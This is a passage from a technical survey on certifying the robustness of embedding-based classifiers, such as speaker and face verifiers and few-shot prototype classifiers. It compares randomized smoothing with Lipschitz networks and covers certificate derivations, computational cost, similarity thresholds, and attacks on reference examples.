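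Since B cannot be negative, averaging can certify a larger radius than voting only if p is below 1/(2 − A). If the correct embeddings lie on their prototype, this limit is 77% for prototypes at right angles, 67% at 60° and 55% at 20°. Averaging therefore helps when the noise changes many predictions and the classes are far apart, while voting is better for stable encoders and similar classes.

This probably explains the result for speakers. With 1,118 people enrolled, some voices are bound to be similar. If the nearest rival centroid is 45° away, an embedding on its own centroid has a margin of 0.38, so averaging certifies only 0.5σ even if the noise has no effect.

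A method between averaging and voting can certify a larger radius than either. The lemma behind these certificates holds for any score between 0 and 1, so we can multiply each signed distance m by a factor t and use the score (1 + tm)/2, cut off at 0 and 1. Setting t = 1 gives averaging, and a very large t gives voting. With t = 4, the stable encoder scores 1 on every copy, as it does under voting. The other encoder's average score is 0.73, which certifies a radius of 0.61σ, more than it gets from averaging or voting. The value of t has to be the same for all inputs, because changing it changes the smoothed classifier. With more than two classes, the system would have to abstain when no class beats every rival.

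### What sampling costs

The running time depends mostly on the size of the encoder and the number of noisy copies. Pautov and colleagues timed their small ConvNet-4 on a V100 GPU. Korzh and colleagues give one approximate time for each speaker encoder, presumably per recording. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, timed majority voting on CIFAR-10 with a large denoiser in front of the classifier. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images with Cohen and colleagues' procedure takes over 1,500 GPU hours, or about 108 seconds per image.

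| System | Noisy copies | Time per input |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNet-4, Pautov and colleagues | batches of 1,000 | 0.044 s |
| ConvNet-4, Pautov and colleagues | batches of 100,000 | 4.7 s |
| Pyannote, Korzh and colleagues | up to 100,000 | 30 s |
| ECAPA-TDNN, Korzh and colleagues | up to 100,000 | 120 s |
| CIFAR-10 with denoiser, Sun and colleagues | 10,000 | 14 s |
| ImageNet, *RRISE* | 100,000 | 108 s |

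The figure of 0.044 seconds may be too low. The algorithm of Pautov and colleagues keeps adding batches of copies until it can separate the prototypes. By their formula, a batch of 1,000 copies can separate two prototypes only if their squared distances from the embedding differ by about 1.6, while a batch of 100,000 needs a difference of only 0.16. Many images should therefore need several small batches but only one large one. Yet the measured time rises about 108-fold when the batch is 100 times as large, which suggests that the number of batches hardly changes. The code may use narrower intervals than those derived in the paper.

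A 1-Lipschitz network needs only one run of the encoder. The guarantee from randomised smoothing covers the smoothed classifier, so a deployed system has to smooth every query, even when nobody wants a radius. According to Sun and colleagues, one smoothed prediction takes 100 copies of the query.

Several recent methods reduce the computation that smoothing needs by weakening the guarantee. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the outcome of the vote and calibrates its predictions on held-out data. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) also replaces the full certificate with a proxy that takes less computation. Its guarantee is "marginal", meaning it holds on average over inputs, not for each input. It could therefore fail on an unusual recording much more often than the stated rate.

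*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces most of the sampling with a formula and is nearly ten times as fast as standard smoothing. But the formula uses a linear approximation of the network near the input. Without a bound on the approximation error, the result is an estimate of the radius, not a certificate.

### How certain each guarantee is

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) argues that smoothing is unsuitable for security-critical uses because even an error rate below 0.1% is too high. At α = 0.001, up to 50 of 50,000 certificates could be wrong on average. The paper adds that lowering the error rate would require many more noisy copies of each input.

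The probability of error is a weaker argument against smoothing than the computation it requires. Hoeffding intervals widen slowly as α falls, so cutting that probability from one in a thousand to one in a billion takes only three times as many noisy copies for the same interval width. If 100,000 copies vote unanimously, the same change lowers the certified radius from 3.8σ to 3.5σ.

Deterministic certificates can also be wrong. Brau and colleagues describe an audit of GloRo, a well-known method for training Lipschitz-bounded networks. A flaw in its reference code let a model appear certified on 98.42% of the MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks within that radius succeeded more often than valid certificates would allow.

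Rounding can also invalidate a certificate, because the proofs assume exact real numbers but deployed networks use floating-point arithmetic. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found counterexamples to the certificates of a formally verified program. An attacker who controls the network's weights can obtain false certificates for ordinary test images at standard radii. To fix this, Murray keeps the Lipschitz constant of the exact network and separately bounds how far rounding can move the outputs anywhere within the radius.

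Such errors can accumulate more in large networks. LipNeXt trains in a 16-bit number format, and each of its 32 blocks applies three matrices that should preserve length exactly. If each of these 96 matrices stretched some vector by 0.1%, the errors could compound to about 10%. A careful certifier would compute an upper bound on the stretch of each trained matrix and divide the certified radius by the product of these bounds.

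Rounding inside the encoder is less of a problem for smoothing, because the smoothing theorems hold for any function f, including the rounded one that the computer actually evaluates. The remaining approximations are in generating the noise and adding it to the input.

### Using an encoder that already exists

Smoothing has a clear advantage for certifying an existing encoder, because most large encoders use attention, which has no global Lipschitz constant. Pixel values are bounded, so such an encoder still has a finite constant on the set of valid images, but it can be enormous.

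An existing encoder may still handle noisy images poorly. Sun and colleagues use a method by Carlini and colleagues that cleans each noisy image with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, before passing it to an ordinary classifier. Both parts can be existing models. For ImageNet, the denoiser has 552 million parameters and the classifier has 305 million.

Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt only on image classification and leave training on large collections of captioned images to future work. Until somebody does that, CLIP has no 1-Lipschitz counterpart, and a user who wants to define classes by text prompts has to use smoothing. LipSim shows that a constrained network can learn to imitate a pretrained one, but it scored about ten points lower on unperturbed images.

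### Where certified accuracy stands

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the two leading approaches to Euclidean perturbations and mentions a recent hybrid. The best comparable results come from ordinary classifiers rather than metric-based ones.

LipNeXt is the strongest recent Lipschitz network. To avoid shrinking the margins, it uses layers that preserve distances almost everywhere:

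1. Its weight matrices are orthogonal, so they only rotate or reflect vectors. Each training step multiplies a matrix by a small rotation, and once per epoch the program replaces it with the nearest exactly orthogonal matrix.
2. To combine information from neighbouring pixels, it shifts some of the channels by one position. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution of a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if it is such a shift, possibly with a change of sign.
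3. Its nonlinear step takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest alone.

On 400 ImageNet classes, making a network of this design four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding depth helped less, and going from 64 to 128 blocks gave no further gain.

The table compares the best LipNeXt results with those that Sun and colleagues report for the off-the-shelf denoiser and classifier. Accuracy on unperturbed images is in brackets. Where Sun and colleagues did not test the same radius, the table uses their result at radius 0.5 as a lower bound, because certified accuracy cannot rise as the radius grows.

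| Dataset and radius | LipNeXt | Smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.42 | 55.8% (92.7%) | at least 57.0% (86.6%) |
| ImageNet, 0.14 | 41.2% (57.0%) | at least 64.4% (74.4%) |
| ImageNet, 1 | 22.4% (41.0%) | 52.4% (74.4%) |

On CIFAR-10 the two approaches are close, and LipNeXt is more accurate on unperturbed images. On ImageNet, smoothing certifies more than twice the percentage of images at radius 1, a gap of 30 points. The smoothing percentages for ImageNet are all multiples of 0.2, which suggests a test set of 500 images and a standard error of about two points, far too small to explain the gap. Some of the gap may come from the large pretrained models that smoothing can use, which are an advantage in practice but make the comparison of certificates less fair.

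A smoothed classifier also needs a fixed noise level σ. On CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 certified 57.0% of images at radius 0.5 but none at radius 1, while σ = 1 certified 32.2% at radius 0.5 and 19.3% at radius 1. Sun and colleagues therefore use a second smoothed model to choose σ for each input. If the choice of σ is provably constant within one radius and the classification within another, the final prediction is certified within the smaller radius. The error probabilities of the two guarantees are added together, and the time per image rises from 14 to 23 seconds.

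The gain is modest. On ImageNet, with a classifier fine-tuned for the purpose, this method reached 48.0% certified accuracy at radius 1. This is higher than the 41.0% of an earlier method with variable noise, but lower than the 52.4% of the off-the-shelf models with a fixed σ of 0.5. The method's advantage is that one system covers both small and large radii, including radius 2, where the fixed σ of 0.5 certifies nothing. The proof does not depend on voting, so the method would also work with averaged embeddings.

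### How small the radii are

To compare radii for inputs of different sizes, the table divides some typical radii equally among all the input's values. These values range from −1 to 1 for audio and from 0 to 1 for images.

| Input | Number of values | Radius | Change per value | In steps of the file format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three seconds of speech | 48,000 | 0.003 | 0.000014 | 0.45 of a 16-bit step |
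| CIFAR-10 image | 3,072 | 0.14 | 0.0025 | 0.65 of an 8-bit step |
| CIFAR-10 image | 3,072 | 0.42 | 0.0076 | 1.9 8-bit steps |
| Photograph, 224 × 224 pixels | 150,528 | 1 | 0.0026 | 0.66 of an 8-bit step |

By this measure, a radius of 1 on ImageNet is about as strong as a radius of 0.14 on CIFAR-10. Both allow less than one step of brightness per value. The certificates also cover an attacker who concentrates the change. For the speech recording, putting the whole distance of 0.003 into a single sample changes it by about 98 steps.

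Attacks on speech can be much larger than the certified radius and still be inaudible. *Learning to fool the speaker recognition* (2020) describes perturbations with a signal-to-noise ratio of up to 57.2 decibels that fooled a speaker recogniser but that people could not hear. For a three-second recording with a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.1, this ratio corresponds to a distance of about 0.03, ten times the certified radius in the table. The attacked model had no smoothing, so this does not show that such an attack would work against a smoothed model, but the certificate does not rule one out.

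The noise is even larger. At σ = 0.01, a typical noise vector for this recording has length 2.2, about 700 times the certified radius, so the encoder must recognise speakers in recordings far outside the certified region. The ratio is so large because the length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of values in the recording, while the radius stays a small multiple of σ.

### An experiment that would settle the comparison

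The papers on metric-based classifiers do not share a benchmark. Their tasks, encoders, noise levels and numbers of classes differ, so nobody can rank the methods from the published radii.

One few-shot dataset would be enough for a fair test. *mini*ImageNet is a good choice because smoothing results for it already exist. All methods should use the same query images, the same support images, and prototypes of length one. The test needs two encoders:

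- An ordinary encoder with a denoiser provides the noisy embeddings. A single set of 100,000 copies per query is enough to compute the voting, averaging and intermediate certificates.
- A 1-Lipschitz encoder provides a certificate from its raw output. LipNeXt already produces one vector per image just before its classification layer, so prototypes could replace that layer.

Each smoothing certificate should cover every rival prototype where its proof requires this, and its total error probability, including the error from repeated tests on the sample, should be 0.001. The researchers should choose σ on validation classes, because choosing the best σ for each radius on the test images would combine results from several models into a curve that no single model achieves.

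The test needs two versions to account for pretraining. In the first, both encoders would learn only from the 64 training classes, which compares the certificates themselves. In the second, each method could use any outside data and models, which is closer to the choice a practitioner faces. Judging by the ImageNet results, smoothing would probably win the second version at large radii. The first version is harder to predict, but the 1-Lipschitz encoder has its best chance there at small radii.

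The results should show certified accuracy against radius for several computing budgets per query, and accuracy under one strong attack adapted to each model. With 10,000 queries, the standard error would be at most half a percentage point. Processing 100,000 copies of each query would take about 13 hours on one graphics processor at the speed of Pautov and colleagues' encoder. The same work would take about 390 hours with a denoiser as slow as the one Sun and colleagues used for CIFAR-10.

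## Thresholds, new classes and tampered reference examples

Voting over noisy copies often certifies a larger radius than averaging, but only for the decision that was put to the vote. A bound on how far the smoothed embedding g can move applies to every decision that depends on g, including whether to accept a claimed identity, and it still applies when somebody adds a class or an attacker has altered the reference examples.

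### Accepting or rejecting a claimed identity

In verification, a person claims an identity, and the system accepts the claim if the new recording or photograph is similar enough to the enrolment vector c for that identity. *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019), for example, accepts a pair of face images if their cosine similarity exceeds 0.448, the value at which false acceptances and false rejections were equally common.

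The formula of Korzh and colleagues requires the two nearest centroids, so they state that their method cannot be applied to speaker verification, which uses only one. However, the bounds underlying the formula do not require a second centroid.

Suppose the system accepts when the distance d = |g(x) − c| is below a threshold τ. A change δ to the input moves g by at most L|δ|, so it changes d by at most L|δ|. The decision therefore stays the same within the radius

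|τ − d|/L.

This covers rejections as well as acceptances. For a 1-Lipschitz encoder, such as the one by Ghazanfari and colleagues, the radius is |τ − d|.

If the system instead accepts when the inner product s = g·c is above a threshold t, the lemma behind the inverse Gaussian bound gives a larger radius. Let c have length one, and give each noisy copy the score (1 + f·c)/2, which lies between 0 and 1. The average score is (1 + s)/2, and the claim stays accepted until this average falls to (1 + t)/2. The certified radius is

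σ(Φ⁻¹((1 + s)/2) − Φ⁻¹((1 + t)/2)).

With s = 0.7 and t = 0.4, the certified radius is 0.51σ, compared with 0.38σ from the global constant. For a rejected claim, where s is below t, the two terms are swapped. An impostor with s = 0.1 has a certified rejection radius of 0.40σ.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the same kind of bound for a classifier's average confidence score and found a way to enlarge the radius. The average similarity can be 0.7 because every noisy copy has a similarity of 0.7, or because 85% have a similarity of 1 and the rest −1. The radius of 0.51σ is exact in the second case if a flat boundary separates the two groups, but far too cautious in the first.

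Their method estimates what share of the copies scores above each of several levels, then bounds how fast each share can fall. If all of 100,000 copies have a similarity of 0.7, a single level certifies a radius of 1.57σ at α = 0.001, while the average alone certifies 0.49σ after the deduction for sampling error. The same refinement would work for the distance to a boundary between two classes.

Voting can also certify verification if the system treats "accept" and "reject" as two classes. The system can require more than a simple majority to accept. If a share p of the noisy copies passes and the system requires a share q, the radius is σ|Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)|. Raising q from 50% to 90% increases the rejection radius of an impostor with p = 20% from 0.84σ to 2.12σ, but it reduces the acceptance radius of a genuine speaker with p = 95% from 1.64σ to 0.36σ. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous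 Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) uses the same trade-off to detect unsafe inputs, where a low voting threshold makes alarms harder to suppress.

Averaging makes it easier to change the similarity threshold later. For example, a bank that wants a stricter threshold for large payments can compute the new radius from the stored value of s. With voting, it has to recount, which requires the similarity of every noisy copy.

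### Why smoothing needs its own threshold

A threshold chosen for ordinary normalised embeddings does not carry over to smoothed ones, because the smoothed embedding g usually has length less than one. This length affects the comparison with a fixed threshold, but it cancels when a classifier compares prototypes, because it affects all of them in the same way.

The direction of the error depends on the measure. For unit vectors, the face threshold of 0.448 is equivalent to a distance of 1.05.

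- If the system compares inner products, it rejects too many people. A smoothed embedding of length 0.6 with a cosine similarity of 0.7 has an inner product of only 0.42.
- If it compares distances, it can accept anyone. A smoothed embedding of length 0.3 at right angles to c lies 1.04 from it, just inside the threshold. An input whose noisy embeddings average out to zero is at distance 1 from every enrolled person.

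The second error is a serious security hole that can be exploited without a carefully optimised attack. The remedy is to choose the threshold on smoothed embeddings of known matching and non-matching pairs. Korzh and colleagues measured a small rise in equal error rate after smoothing, which suggests that this reduces accuracy only slightly at σ = 0.01.

Another option is to rescale g to length one and keep using cosine similarity. Acceptances are then easy to certify because |g| is at most one, so the cosine similarity is at least as large as the inner product whenever the inner product is positive, and the radius above remains valid for the same t. Rejections are harder to certify because an attack can shorten g, and a small change can then turn its direction a lot.

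Suppose the angle between g and c is φ, and the system rejects angles above φ_t. If φ is at most 90° larger than φ_t, the rejection is safe within

|g|·sin(φ − φ_t)/L.

At the face threshold, φ_t is 63.4°. An impostor at 80° has a certified radius of 0.29σ if g has length 0.8, but only 0.07σ if g has length 0.2. The direction of g alone is therefore not enough to certify a radius, so a system that rescales g must first compute a lower confidence bound on its length.

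### Adding a class

Enrolling a new speaker leaves L unchanged. The system computes the distance γ_new from the stored embedding to the boundary with the new prototype, and the new margin is the smaller of γ_new and the old margin γ. If the new prototype is now the nearest, the prediction changes and the system must recompute the margin. Neither case requires running the encoder on the old recording again. With voting, avoiding that rerun requires all the noisy embeddings to have been stored, as it does when a CLIP user writes new prompts.

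Many systems also return "unknown" when the nearest speaker is not similar enough. When such a system names a speaker, the certified radius is the smaller of the classification radius and the acceptance radius.

Each new rival seems to require another share of the permitted error probability, but a single bound on the whole embedding avoids this. Let ĝ be the mean of n noisy embeddings of length one. Its expected distance from g is at most 1/√n, and replacing one copy moves it by at most 2/n. McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's from sums to other functions of independent samples, then gives

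|ĝ − g| ≤ (1 + √(2 ln(1/α)))/√n

with probability at least 1 − α. For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the right-hand side is 0.015.

Moving an embedding by 0.015 changes its distance to any boundary by at most 0.015. The system can therefore compute the margin from ĝ and subtract 0.015 to get a lower bound that holds for all present and future classes at once. The deduction for a single rival is 0.012, so covering an unlimited number requires a deduction about a quarter larger. Rescaling also requires a lower bound on the length of g, which is |ĝ| − 0.015.

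### Small changes to the reference examples

So far the attacker could change only the input x. An attacker may also be able to tamper with the reference examples, because users often collect the support set for few-shot learning from the internet, and a speaker recognition system may enrol people from recordings made over an insecure connection.

Suppose an attacker can move every reference input by up to ρ and x by up to r. If the system also uses g to embed the references, we can derive a certificate. Let d_1 be the distance to the nearest prototype and d_k the distance to the second-nearest.

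1. Each reference embedding moves by at most Lρ, so their mean, the prototype, moves by at most Lρ.
2. The embedding of x moves by at most Lr.
3. By the triangle inequality, the distance to any prototype changes by at most L(r + ρ).
4. The nearest prototype therefore stays nearest as long as d_1 + L(r + ρ) < d_k − L(r + ρ).

Solving for r gives the certified radius

r = (d_k − d_1)/(2L) − ρ.

With d_1 = 0.3, d_k = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.19 for clean references and 0.14 for ρ = 0.05. If the attacker can alter only T of the K references in each class, the deduction shrinks from ρ to ρT/K. The formula uses the cruder margin from the triangle inequality because altered references can move the decision boundary. It holds for Euclidean distance and plain means, not means rescaled to length one, because rescaling a short mean would magnify its movement.

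For verification against a single reference recording, the same argument gives |τ − d|/L − ρ.

Pautov and colleagues smooth only the input to be classified. They average the unsmoothed embeddings f of the references, and f has no useful Lipschitz bound. A tiny change to one reference could move its embedding by up to 2 and the prototype by up to 2/K, so their certificate assumes clean references. Smoothing the references would remove this assumption, but it would require a set of noisy copies for each reference, and the radius would have to be reduced to account for sampling error in the prototypes.

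### References that an attacker replaces completely

A bound on ρ does not help if the attacker can replace a reference image with a different one. *FCert* (Wang, Zou and Jia, 2024) certifies few-shot classifiers against this stronger attack, where the attacker knows the encoder and replaces T references in total or T in every class.

FCert averages distances rather than reference embeddings. For each class, it measures the distance from the test embedding to each of the K references, discards the K′ largest and K′ smallest distances, and averages the rest. It then predicts the class with the smallest trimmed average.

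Take five references per class and K′ = 2, so that only the middle distance remains:

- The predicted class has distances 0.2, 0.3, **0.4**, 0.5 and 0.8.
- The rival class has distances 0.6, 0.8, **0.9**, 1.0 and 1.1.

The attacker's best move in the predicted class is to replace the nearest reference with a very distant one, which raises the middle distance from 0.4 to 0.5. In the rival class, replacing the most distant reference with a very near one lowers the middle distance from 0.9 to 0.8. One replacement in each class therefore does not change the prediction, because 0.5 is less than 0.8. Two in each class would change it, because the middle distance would be 0.8 in the predicted class and 0.6 in the rival class. If the attacker can make only two replacements in total, the prediction stays the same however they are divided between the classes.

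Wang and colleagues prove that this count is tight, meaning that one more replacement can always produce a wrong class or a tie. The guarantee cannot extend beyond K′ replacements in a class, and K′ must be less than half of K. The guarantee also works in reverse, so it is useful even to a user who never sees the clean references. If the user's set differs from the clean one in at most T examples, a certificate for T computed on the user's set shows that the clean set would give the same prediction.

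In tests with CLIP and DINOv2, another large image encoder, FCert matched ordinary methods on clean references. Its certified accuracy exceeded the accuracy that ordinary prototypes kept under one attack. FCert took 0.36 milliseconds to classify a bird photograph with CLIP embeddings, compared with 0.34 for ordinary prototypes.

Ordinary prototype classifiers with normalised embeddings have a weak certificate of this kind, although Wang and colleagues say they have none. When each prototype is the mean of five references, replacing one reference moves the prototype by at most 0.4, so the prediction is safe if the second-nearest prototype is more than 0.4 farther away than the nearest.

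FCert assumes a trustworthy encoder and an unaltered test input. Wang and colleagues leave attacks on both the references and the test input to future work, but smoothing the test embedding covers them. Moving the test input x by r changes every distance, and therefore every trimmed average, by at most Lr. If the worst replacements leave the predicted class's average at 0.5 and its closest rival's at 0.8, the prediction cannot change for r below 0.3/(2L), or 0.19σ. This bound requires ordinary Euclidean distance, not the squared distance that FCert uses by default.

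### Adding text and a smoothed encoder

*Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025) extends FCert to encoders such as CLIP that also embed text. The method, LeFCert, takes the trimmed distance for each class and adds a weighted distance from the test image to the class's text embedding. The weight is a trimmed average of the distances between the references and that text embedding, so a few altered references have limited influence on it.

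Lai and colleagues want the text to count for more when the references agree with it, and their first formula does this by multiplying by a similarity. Their final formula multiplies by a distance instead, so the text counts for less when the references agree with it. The certificate holds with either formula. A more dangerous error is a misprint in the theorem, which lists the distances from largest to smallest and so swaps its upper and lower bounds. The proof in the appendix has the correct order.

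Two variants, LeFCert-L and LeFCert-LD, use a smoothed encoder with the Lipschitz constant of Pautov and colleagues. They assume that the attacker alters T references, each by at most 0.1. With σ = 1, each distance can then change by at most 0.08, and the program tries every choice of altered references. LeFCert-LD also denoises the image with a diffusion model before encoding it.

The table gives certified accuracy on *tiered*ImageNet, a few-shot subset of ImageNet, with five classes and ten references per class. T is the total number of altered references.

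| Method | Permitted change | T = 0 | T = 1 | T = 3 | T = 5 | T = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCert | any | 92% | 88% | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| LeFCert | any | 98% | 96% | 92% | 0% | 0% |
| LeFCert-L | 0.1 | 84% | 66% | 42% | 20% | 8% |
| LeFCert-LD | 0.1 | 96% | 94% | 74% | 62% | 48% |

Text helps considerably at T = 3, even allowing for the test having only 50 images. Both methods without smoothing drop to zero at T = 5 because they discard four distances at each end, so a fifth altered reference can affect the distances they keep.

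The smoothed variants avoid this drop only because they face a much weaker attacker. If pixel values run from zero to one, a distance of 0.1 lets the attacker change about 650 of the 150,528 values in an image by one brightness step each. Lai and colleagues call this threat model more realistic, but an attacker who supplies a reference image has little reason to keep the changes that small.

Their allowance for sampling error is also too small, because they apply Hoeffding's inequality to the distance between two averaged embeddings as if it were an average of individual distances. For 1,000 noisy copies and α = 0.001, this gives an allowance of 0.12. The bound on the whole embedding gives 0.15 for each average, and so up to 0.30 for the distance between two of them, which is nearly four times the change the attack itself can cause. The percentages for the smoothed variants are therefore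 estimates. With 100,000 copies the allowance would be 0.03, but LeFCert-LD already takes about an hour for the 50 images with 1,000.

Another variant, LeFCert-C, certifies many test images together. The attacker must choose one set of altered references for all of them, and a set that flips one prediction may not flip another. In a larger test with T = 4, joint certification raised certified accuracy on *tiered*ImageNet from 71% to 85% without smoothing.

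### What remains outside the certificate

A certified radius applies to only one recording, so a system that relies on certificates has to compute a new one for each recording, even from the same speaker. Developers can use held-out recordings to estimate how often the radius will exceed a chosen value r. If 300 independent recordings all have a radius above r, then we can be 95% confident that at least 99% of similar recordings do too.

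The certificate is also limited by its use of the Euclidean norm. *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks on State-of-the-art Speaker Recognition Systems* (2021) describes Gaussian smoothing as not certifiable for other norms, although it worked well in practice against attacks that limit the change to each sample. A Euclidean radius r does certify against such attacks, but only up to r/√D per sample for a recording with D samples. This bound is tiny for long recordings, and Korzh and colleagues consider it unattainable to have a certificate that does not shrink with length. Certifying against attacks that limit the number of changed samples, or the sum of the changes, requires other kinds of noise and a new derivation of L.

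The certificate also covers only changes to the representation that receives the noise. Park and colleagues compared adding noise to the waveform with adding it to a log-mel spectrogram, which records the loudness of different frequency bands over time. At σ = 0.02, the spectrogram version certified 68.4% of environmental sounds at some positive radius, and the waveform version certified 65.5%. The higher figure does not mean better protection, because an attacker changes the sound, and a small change to the waveform can be a large change to the spectrogram.

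Processing applied after the noise also affects the certificates. When Park and colleagues clipped noisy keyword recordings to values between −1 and 1, the share with a positive radius fell from 92.3% to 80.1% at σ = 0.0025. Their figures imply a root-mean-square amplitude of one, so clipping removed much of the speech. The certificates remained valid, but only for a classifier that includes the clipping, so a deployed system has to clip in the same way for them to apply.

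Deepfakes fall outside the threat model because a cloned voice is a new recording rather than a small change to a genuine one. If it resembles the enrolled speaker closely enough, the system accepts it and may certify the acceptance with a large radius.

*Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models* (Kushnir, Kozodae and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for computing an upper bound on the probability that a deepfake detector mistakes a generated recording for a real one. The method draws many samples from a speech generator and runs the detector on them. It needs no access to the detector's internals and works for generators that were absent from the detector's training data.

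Their bound relies on an approximate estimate of how much the detector's scores vary. A simpler calculation avoids this estimate by counting only whether each generated recording fools the detector. If the detector catches all of 1,000 independent samples, its error rate is below 0.7% with 99.9% confidence. Both bounds apply only to the tested generator and the texts and voices used to produce the samples. An attacker who searches for a recording that fools the detector can succeed even if the average error rate is very low.
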